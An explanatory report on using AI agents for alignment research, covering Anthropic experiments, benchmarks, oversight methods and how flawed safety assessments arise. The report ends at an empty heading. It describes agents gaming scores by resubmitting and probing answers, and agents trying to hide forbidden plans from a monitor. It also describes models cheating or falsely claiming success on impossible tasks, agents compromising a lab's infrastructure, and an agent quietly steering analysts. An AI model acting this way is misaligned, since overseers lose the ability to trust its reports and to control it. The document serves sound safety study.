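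Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development so that alignment research can keep up. It expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could stop alone immediately, but thinks this would mostly change which company was in front. A joint pause would need a way to check that developers in several countries had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the arms-control treaties that Anthropic uses as models needed decades to develop inspections and trust.

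## What AI alignment researchers have done so far

AI agents can already do some alignment research from first idea to final result. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, where researchers have run two experiments with teams of Claude agents. The agents proposed methods, tested them and built on one another's findings. In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to score the results before the agents began.

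### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Wen and four colleagues, including Jan Leike, published the first experiment in April 2026. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the AI. The strong model learns from training examples that the weak model has labeled with many mistakes. Ideally, the strong model ends up better than the weak one.

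The score needs a floor and a ceiling. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The floor is the weak model's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers instead. The share of the gap recovered is

(accuracy after weak supervision − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor is 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a strong model that reaches 65 percent has recovered a quarter of the gap.

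Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

One of the agents' ideas was to discard half of the training data. The method used the strong model's internal representations to check whether the weak teacher had given similar examples the same label, and kept the half whose labels fitted best. It recovered 75 percent of the gap. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking such ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, as Leike had predicted in 2022. They expect checking to become harder if training rewards agents only for results.

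The experiment provides little evidence about whether people or agents would do better with equal time. Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. A company that only wants the result can ignore these differences, because it can buy more agent hours at $22 each.

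The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing a detailed workflow made the agents perform worse.

The 97 percent figure somewhat overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and use the scores to improve them. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random starting values, kept the one that scored best by chance and used it to train the next round. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. On a maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was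 usually right and had the strong model choose it, without using the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified the hacks they found, but hadn't foreseen any of them.

The agents' results on tasks they hadn't practised on are more informative. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding. The second best recovered 75 percent in maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their set-up was the reason, since they tried only one idea and used a crude way of reading the model's preferences. Still, the agents' methods suited two small models and a particular set of data, and nobody had yet shown that they would help with a model a company would release.

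### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task and made cheating harder. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), social bias, privacy violations, following instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

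Chen and colleagues used three to five public benchmarks for each failure and measured how far training had moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one on each. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that covers 90 percent of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 percent. This meant an agent couldn't score well by fixing deception on one test and neglecting the others. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

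Four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then searched for fixes in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it.

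The agents never saw the test questions, and each failure had an extra benchmark hidden from them. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly every failure in Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. So the fixes generalised partly because people had assembled several good tests for each failure.

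For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 fixes for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the researchers.

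Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Under the scoring rules, neglecting one benchmark was enough to give a method a zero, and a researcher who saw that score might well have fixed the method quickly. A fairer comparison would let people test and revise for as long as the agents did.

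Agents would still cost less than researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while each researcher earned $150. Chen and colleagues thought their results supported a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

They also tested whether people should tell the agents where to start. Thirty runs began with a researcher's idea, which the agent had to try properly before it could move on, and thirty began with whatever the agent chose. The two sets did about equally well. Both sets drew on the same survey of human research, and on sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on a single published approach. The result therefore doesn't show that human ideas are worthless to agents, only that one more suggestion from an experienced researcher adds little once the agents have read the field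 and have a score to improve.

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, from their reported results for cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

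### A model that trains its successor

In the plans described earlier, each generation of AI helps to align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). The early version had been through some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does before a release.

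Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, and it could create training data but not new training methods. The researchers rejected any solution that made one failure significantly worse, made Opus 4.8 better at detecting tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples, while published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

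This is the closest anyone has come to showing that the first link of the chain can hold, and it worked with a model that Anthropic sells. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same audit that produced the 65 percent, whereas in the main experiments Petri had been an independent check. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive long further training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable. The audit covers ten familiar kinds of misbehaviour, which is much less than the overall safety assessment that the full plan requires.

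### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher also has to decide which experiment to run next, what a result means and which problems deserve attention. People in the field call this research taste, and AI's record on it is mixed.

Anthropic compared the next steps that its models proposed with those that human researchers had taken. At 129 moments where the researcher had gone wrong, the model's choice was better between 51 and 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had done well, it was better only about 20 percent of the time. Some of this difference is built into the test, because more alternatives would improve on a wrong turn than on a good decision. Across the two sets combined, even the best result is about 42 percent. Such a model is useful to a researcher who suspects a mistake, but a good researcher who always took its advice would usually end up worse off.

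*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower kind of judgement. Its eight AI research problems include one kind of alignment work, training models to withstand adversarial prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does all the programming, so a model can't make up for poor experiments with good programming. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

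The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed, so a model that takes 10 hours when the expert took 20 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the time they took, has doubled only about every 15 months.

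The models were still weak at telling real improvements from chance. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A researcher who mistakes luck for progress can waste months, and the mistake is harder to notice without a reliable final score.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found adjustments to known recipes, combinations of published methods and some modifications, but no inventions. None of the human experts' submissions counted as an invention either. People may be able to solve these problems well without inventing anything, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether models could invent something if they had to.

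### When nobody supplies the score

Nearly all the successes so far have been on well-specified tasks, where a test fixed in advance can score the result. Much of alignment consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and may divide competent experts. Examples include estimating how likely a new model is to be scheming and deciding which kinds of misbehaviour to worry about next.

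Progress has been fastest where researchers can decide in advance how to score success, but part of that pattern comes from what they can measure. If an agent did excellent work on a fuzzy problem, there would be no score to report. The lack of evidence therefore leaves agents' ability on such problems uncertain, and is only weak evidence that they lack it.

One of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests comes close to isolating the difference. They hid the scoring on four of their problems, so models had to work out how to measure their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. The human experts had done the ordinary version, so nobody knows how much their scores would have fallen. Opus 5.0 did handle the change more sensibly. It often built its own test from public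 data that resembled the hidden data it expected, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got misleading results.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tested models' judgement about safety research by asking them which of two research proposals was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points, so Fable 5 barely beat it. However, the pairs were ones on which researchers felt strongly and tended to agree. The standard was also the researchers' opinion, because nobody had carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally have been right.

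Wen and colleagues argue that every hour an AI agent saves on a well-specified problem is an hour a person can spend on a vaguer one. This is plausible, but people would also need time to design tests that agents can't cheat on, and Wen and colleagues expect this design work to become the main bottleneck.

Anthropic hopes, more ambitiously, that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to judge fuzzy work. But Wen and colleagues could tell which methods worked only because they had the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks have no known correct answers to measure a method against, so people would have to trust that a method carries over from tasks that do. One of the agents' two best methods did not carry over even from maths to coding.

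People can also make a vague problem measurable by building a benchmark for it, as others had already done for deception and sycophancy. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could speed this up by writing a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. This method can't help with a failure that nobody has noticed, and a more capable model may fail in ways that its predecessors did not.

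Some tests will also be slow even when people know what to look for. Each attempt in the main experiments took about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

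There is little evidence from other fields about whether skill at checkable work carries over to fuzzy work, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Persuasion is one of the few fuzzy skills for which researchers can compare test scores with real-world results. Across nearly 20,000 conversations in a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli finds no sign of a similar effect outside experiments. This is a reason to be wary of test scores on fuzzy skills, but we can't infer much more from it because persuading voters is so unlike alignment research.

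### How agents sway the people who decide

In all of these experiments, people make the unscored decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for now, people also make them at the leading AI companies. But people who work with an agent may be deciding less independently than they think.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial for Anthropic with 50 professional analysts. Each used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end the programme. According to Turner (2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*), they had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent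 would favour for each choice. The agent was instructed to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when 50 percent would have meant it had no influence. The agent's lean also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a position they had already taken. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

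The effect on method is too large to be chance, although KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be chance. The choices of method may have affected the recommendation more, because in an exploratory analysis the coin tosses alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

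The analysts spent only about an hour on an invented problem, and might have resisted more if their own research had been at stake. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake and may have been a sensible way to save time. But the coin tosses split the agents' preferences evenly between the options, whereas copies of one model in a real laboratory would probably tend to favour the same one. If all the agents had favoured the same option, about 43 of the 50 analysts would have chosen it at the rate in this trial, and most would not have mentioned the agent when explaining why.

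## Why safety research by AI could look right and be wrong

AI agents can mislead people without being dishonest. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a company could follow the generation-by-generation plan with agents that aren't scheming, have people check the results at length, and still release a dangerously misaligned model that everyone believed was safe. A misaligned AI might also sabotage the research on purpose, but their argument doesn't assume this.

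An AI agent might misjudge what an experiment shows, and the reviewers might miss the error. Even if every paper is sound, whoever writes the overall safety assessment might combine the findings badly and end up far too confident.

Neither error requires a hidden aim. Agents learn partly from human feedback, so if graders regularly mistake a certain kind of weak argument for a strong one, training teaches the agents to make that kind of argument. Models already produce convincing but false proofs and exaggerate how much of a job they have finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on coding tasks that had no solution, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent. The testers could recognise the false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows in advance whether an open research problem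 has a solution.

### What makes a task hard to supervise

A task can be easy to supervise even when nobody can write down an exact rule for it. People can almost always tell whether a photograph contains a bus, so a model can learn from their answers. Models learned to write well in much the same way. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of reviews, but consistent ones don't, so collecting more feedback only teaches the model the mistake more precisely.

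One hard task in alignment is deciding what a measurement means. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, signals inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a good result reveals about an AI in a situation it has never met. Researchers who make AI more capable mostly avoid this difficulty. If they want a model to write better code, they can train it, measure its code and try again.

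Some tasks that look well specified also require judgements of this kind. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to build and how to interpret the results. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran mostly avoided this problem, because people had already made the hard judgements when they chose the benchmarks.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He expects that building an aligned AI researcher of roughly human ability will take mostly empirical research, which he thinks people have a good record of evaluating because they can test each interpretation of a result with another experiment. But he agrees that somebody would still have to combine the results into an accurate estimate of the risk, and that this partly requires thinking and arguing. He hopes people can do this without much help from AI, though Bowkis and colleagues count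 it among the tasks that people are worst at judging.

### Why people may miss an AI's errors

Human research contains errors too, and human reviewers miss many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from automated research.

Training pushes agents to produce work that people approve of. Human researchers want approval too, but they haven't been through millions of adjustments designed to win it. Suppose an agent makes ninety obvious kinds of mistake and ten subtle ones, and reviewers penalise every mistake they see. Training removes the obvious ones and may leave all ten subtle ones. The reviewers then find almost nothing wrong and could easily conclude that the work has become reliable.

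Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might ruin a test for scheming by giving a file a name that reveals the test to the model. This is easy to fix once somebody notices, but a human reviewer is unlikely to check for it because a human researcher probably wouldn't make that mistake.

The volume of research is also a problem. Reviewers with more to read are more likely to hurry, and an assessment that draws on thousands of papers has many more hidden connections than one that draws on twenty.

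People may be unable to understand some arguments at all, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in more data than anyone could read. An AI might explain such an argument in simpler terms, but people would then have to trust that the explanation matched the argument.

Finally, copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This reason has the most direct evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes too, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies made forecasts on 568 questions,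 and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell in proportion. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Asking more models helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The questions explain some of this, since a tempting wrong answer can fool people too, and a vote that includes weak models will often do worse than the strongest one. Still, a company that had one AI check another's safety research would get much less than an independent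 second opinion.

AI reviewers catch some errors that people overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for reading the underlying code and finding that it didn't match the paper. People rarely have the patience for that, and safety research would benefit from it too. A second person can confirm such a mismatch, but it is much harder to confirm that an honesty test really measures honesty.

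### Ten papers with one shared assumption

It is easy to make mistakes when combining evidence from several papers, even when the uncertainty reported in each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten may depend on the same theory of how models behave, for example that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

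Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them bring the odds down to

1/4 × (1/2)^10 = 1/4,096,

or a chance of about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that they are worthless if it is. There is then a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.02 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is still 20 percent:

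0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%.

The second calculation gives a risk about 80 times higher than the first, although no individual paper contains a mistake. A company willing to accept a risk of 0.1 percent would release the model after the first calculation and hold it back after the second.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
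| Ten papers that share the assumption | 2% |
| Twenty papers that share the assumption | 2% |
| Ten papers that share it and one that doesn't | 1% |

Ten more papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the chance that their shared assumption is false. One paper that rests on a different assumption would halve the risk, as would a study that cut the chance of the shared assumption being false from 10 percent to 5. AI agents can produce papers in bulk, but the assessment needs papers that rest on different assumptions, and copies of one model may be poor at producing those.

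The calculation simplifies by holding the chance that the assumption is false at 10 percent. Ten favourable papers should raise or lower that chance, depending on how the tests would fail. Suppose that when the assumption is true, a safe model passes every test and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If a false assumption makes the tests so easy that any model passes, ten passes are slightly more likely when the assumption is false. The chance that it is false then rises to about 12 percent, and the risk to about 2.5 percent. If a false assumption instead makes the results random, ten passes in a row would be very unlikely, so the assumption is almost certainly true and the risk is only about 0.03 percent. A shared assumption is therefore most dangerous when its failure would make every model look safe.

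In practice, the 10 percent would be a guess, and people may not know that the papers share an assumption. Three papers can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them depend on each other. The connections can also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that a set of earlier papers assumed models lacked.

A company could have an agent choose the few most important papers instead of combining thousands, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice. It could also give all AI-written research less weight. If each paper cut the odds by a tenth instead of a half, ten independent papers would lower the risk only from 20 percent to 8 percent. This is a sensible precaution against hidden errors, but the company would lose most of the benefit of having agents do the research.

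### Why trial and error may come too late

Scientists have often shared false beliefs. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 ended that belief. Physicists corrected their mistake because they kept testing what they believed. Researchers correct mistakes less reliably in fields such as psychology, where ideas are harder to test conclusively.

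Software teams correct their mistakes in a similar way. If an agent merges the online shop's six tax formulas wrongly, some customers see the wrong total, somebody complains, and the team restores the old version. Some faults take longer to appear, as PHP's developers found, and some do a lot of damage first. But a wrong refactor (a reorganisation of code that shouldn't affect what it does) usually shows up when people use the program, and the team is still there to repair it.

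A company may discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after it has put the model to work. By then the model might be doing the next round of safety research, with access to the company's computers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the problem of the "first critical try". He argues that people can learn a lot from weaker systems that can't kill them, but at some point they will run one that can, and if they have made a mistake in aligning it, they won't be able to try again. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

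So far, companies have been able to try again after a failure, as OpenAI did after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. If small incidents keep exposing dangerous models before larger ones occur, trial and error will work for longer than Yudkowsky expects. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in today's models is often easy to catch, partly because the models often write down what they intend to do. They worry that methods people could test only on models weaker than humans may fail without warning on stronger ones. Releasing each model gradually could give a company more warning, but only of faults that appear at a small scale.

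### Can people train an AI to do research they can't judge?

An older objection to automated alignment research is that people want an AI to do it because they don't know how, and therefore can't tell whether the AI has done it well. Yudkowsky argues that people who rate an AI's answers make regular, predictable errors, so an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings learns what they will rate highly, even where they are wrong. He adds that any plan powerful enough to remove the danger would rely on facts that people don't know, so they couldn't work out its consequences by inspecting it.

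In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth makes his case with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks real clients are worse off, because a client who knows so little is at least as likely to have hired a fool, or somebody happy to hide the problems, as a real expert. Such a client doesn't notice the failure and so can't correct it.

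Wentworth's argument seems too broad, since people often pay successfully for work they couldn't do themselves. A patient who can't perform knee surgery can tell whether the knee works afterwards, and many people can follow a proof they would never have found. A review posted with Wentworth's essay makes Leike's earlier point that judging work is often easier than producing it. The reviewer still thinks outsourcing is safe only for a very cautious organisation, because a reckless one would ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless plan back.

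Some questions in alignment can be judged only by weighing arguments. There is no equivalent of testing a patient's knee or checking a proof against rules. In 2021, the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how abruptly AI would take off, and many people who followed the debate couldn't tell who was right. An AI's research on such questions might read like one side of that debate and be just as hard to judge.

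Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the client to learn more. Even partial knowledge helps, because someone who has thought about many ways alignment can fail is more likely to notice one. But if people postpone the research until an AI can do it, they also postpone much of the learning that would let them judge its work.

Clymer replied to both critics in February 2025, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*. He agreed that an AI trained to repeat its trainers' opinions will produce poor research. He proposed that developers instead judge how agents reach their conclusions, rewarding them for changing their minds when the evidence changes and for identifying what is uncertain. To stop graders from rewarding agreement, developers would use questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, rather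 than whether guns should be legal. Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then research and debate a hard question, such as whether to release a model, and give a joint answer.

He would again test the agents by withholding recent work from their training, this time everything written after 2020. If they then forecast later events better than people did, and rediscovered the main results of several fields, developers would have good evidence that the method worked. The graders must be able to recognise good ways of improving an opinion, but their own opinions about alignment can be wrong. The agents can also make mistakes, as long as they reach better conclusions than people would.

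The test is the best part of this reply, because events decide whether a forecast was right, so agents can't raise their score by persuading a grader. It is less convincing for alignment. Agents that rediscovered the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 would show that they can match that research, but the research might be wrong about systems far more capable than any that existed at the time.

Clymer also assumes that skill at easy tasks will eventually carry over to hard ones, reasoning that an AI whose skills don't carry over isn't yet catastrophically dangerous. This doesn't follow, because an AI could become dangerous through skills that developers can score, such as breaking into computers, while still judging ambiguous evidence poorly.

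He says his proposal also requires that the agents not be badly misaligned to begin with, and that they not become so as their research gets harder to check.

In the comments, one reader answered that "you will still get slop", meaning subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work, if you train an AI to look as if it is updating its beliefs well. It takes time and expertise to tell whether somebody has weighed evidence well or only writes as if they had, so judging the AI's reasoning is hard for the same reason as judging its work. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, "insofar as humans identify the subtle mistakes they make". This concedes a lot, because the critics' main objection is that people often can't identify those mistakes.

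The critic also objected that an AI might be neither earnest nor plotting, because its aims might be unsettled or might shift with its surroundings. Clymer replied that people are like this too, and guessed that human researchers would still solve alignment given enough time. The critic answered that most groups of people who set out to solve it would end up doing something else, and that people have long experience of how other people go wrong but no comparable experience with AI.

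Clymer's method looks promising for questions whose answers can eventually be checked against what happens. But where only argument can settle a question, he hasn't shown that judging an agent's reasoning is any easier than judging its conclusions, so the critics' objection still applies.

How much this matters depends on how much of alignment consists of such questions. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that an AI with no interesting ideas could still speed up safety work five to ten times by carrying out week-long programming and training tasks while people made the judgements. The critic doubted that enough of the work consisted of such tasks. If agents did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast, but if agents could do only half, it would go at most twice as fast. Time spent checking the agents'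 work would lower both figures.

### Learning from easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on a related task that people can score, and hope that the skill carries over. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment that tests whether a model is honest. They can't reliably score such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions exactly. An agent that gets very good at this may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

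An agent that predicts the results of honesty tests may have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, the agent can predict their results perfectly without having learned anything useful about honesty. Developers can't check this by looking at the agent's own designs, because they can't score those designs, which is why they chose the easier task of prediction.

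Models now do well at some fuzzy work, such as writing, but companies could train for writing directly because people are good judges of it. This success is therefore little evidence of how well models will do on tasks that people judge badly. It is only weak support for the view, which some people hold, that the problem will solve itself as companies train models on a wider range of tasks.

A good theory of how models generalise would be one solution, since developers could then predict whether a skill would carry over without having to score the final task. But Pachocki hopes more powerful AI will help to supply this missing theory, and developers would then be relying on the AI to find the theory they need in order to trust it. The problem isn't completely circular, because a weaker AI might contribute experiments that people can check, as Carlsmith hopes. It is still a reason not to leave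 the theory entirely to a later model.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other remedy is to help people judge the hard task itself, an approach known as scalable oversight. People split a difficult judgement into smaller ones, check those, and combine the answers. In AI debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to a single point that a human judge can decide. If this works, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

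However, some of the smaller questions still require judgement. Someone assessing whether the next model is scheming might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model is. Experts could easily disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate a new string theory paper, even if they received it in small pieces and listened to AIs debate it. He expects less trouble with research at the level of the best human experts, which is all an automated alignment researcher would have to produce at first.

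Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker judges, but also cites earlier tests of four oversight games, all of which worked less well as the supervised AI grew stronger. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), listening to a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. After accounting for what each judge believed beforehand, the researchers found that debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs but did not help weaker AI judges do so. That is encouraging for human oversight, but less so for a company that wants to save time by using a weaker, trusted model as the judge.

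A debate can also lead the judge to the right verdict but leave them with a false impression about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an AI can do this through its choice and framing of true statements. This might not harm a judge who is deciding only one narrow point, but somebody writing an overall safety assessment would carry the false impression into their next judgement.

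Putting the answers back together may be harder still. Most of these methods assume that the conclusion is sound if every part is, as in a proof. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and the ten-paper example shows how large the error can be when people treat related probabilities as independent. Engineers who assess other dangerous systems sometimes map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the same technique here, though such a map can include only the connections that somebody has noticed.

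Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people would have less to read and fewer connections to trace. The new studies would be scored by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original research were wrong, new studies that captured it faithfully would score well and also be wrong.

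Researchers could test all of these methods with current models, using questions whose answers they already know. For example, beginners could use debate to judge work in a field where experts can check their verdicts, or agents could work on a problem that people solved after the agents' training data ended. The results would show how much better people judge work with a method than they do alone. They wouldn't show whether the method still works on research that no expert can check.

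## Whether the chance to use AI for safety will come and be taken

Methods for checking AI's alignment research are useful only if people have time to apply them. The generation-by-generation plan needs a period when AI is good enough to do the research but not yet too dangerous to rely on. During that period, a company has to get the research done, check it and use it on the next model.

AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful for safety, or so soon afterward that there is too little time to use it. Companies might take people out of the process to go faster, or spend nearly all their computing power on making models more capable. Any of these could make the plan fail even if every agent were honest.

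Some dangerous skills seem to be arriving before good judgement. By July 2026, agents could compromise OpenAI's research infrastructure, yet Claude Fable 5 barely beat chance at picking the better of two safety research proposals. But the window for using AI on safety has no single opening or closing date. It is already partly open for alignment problems that come with a score, because agents do well on those. It may never open for fuzzier work, if only an AI too capable to trust can do that work.

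The length of the window depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that 18 months of progress, at the pace of 2024 and 2025, separate an AI that is good enough to help with safety from one that is too dangerous. If models now improve twice as fast, the window lasts nine months. Alignment research that also went twice as fast would still complete 18 months' worth of work in that time, but at 1.3 times the old pace it would complete only about 12 months' worth. The most important factor is therefore whether alignment research speeds up as much as model progress does. Some of the work around it, such as a board's deliberations or the passage of a law, won't speed up much.

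### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

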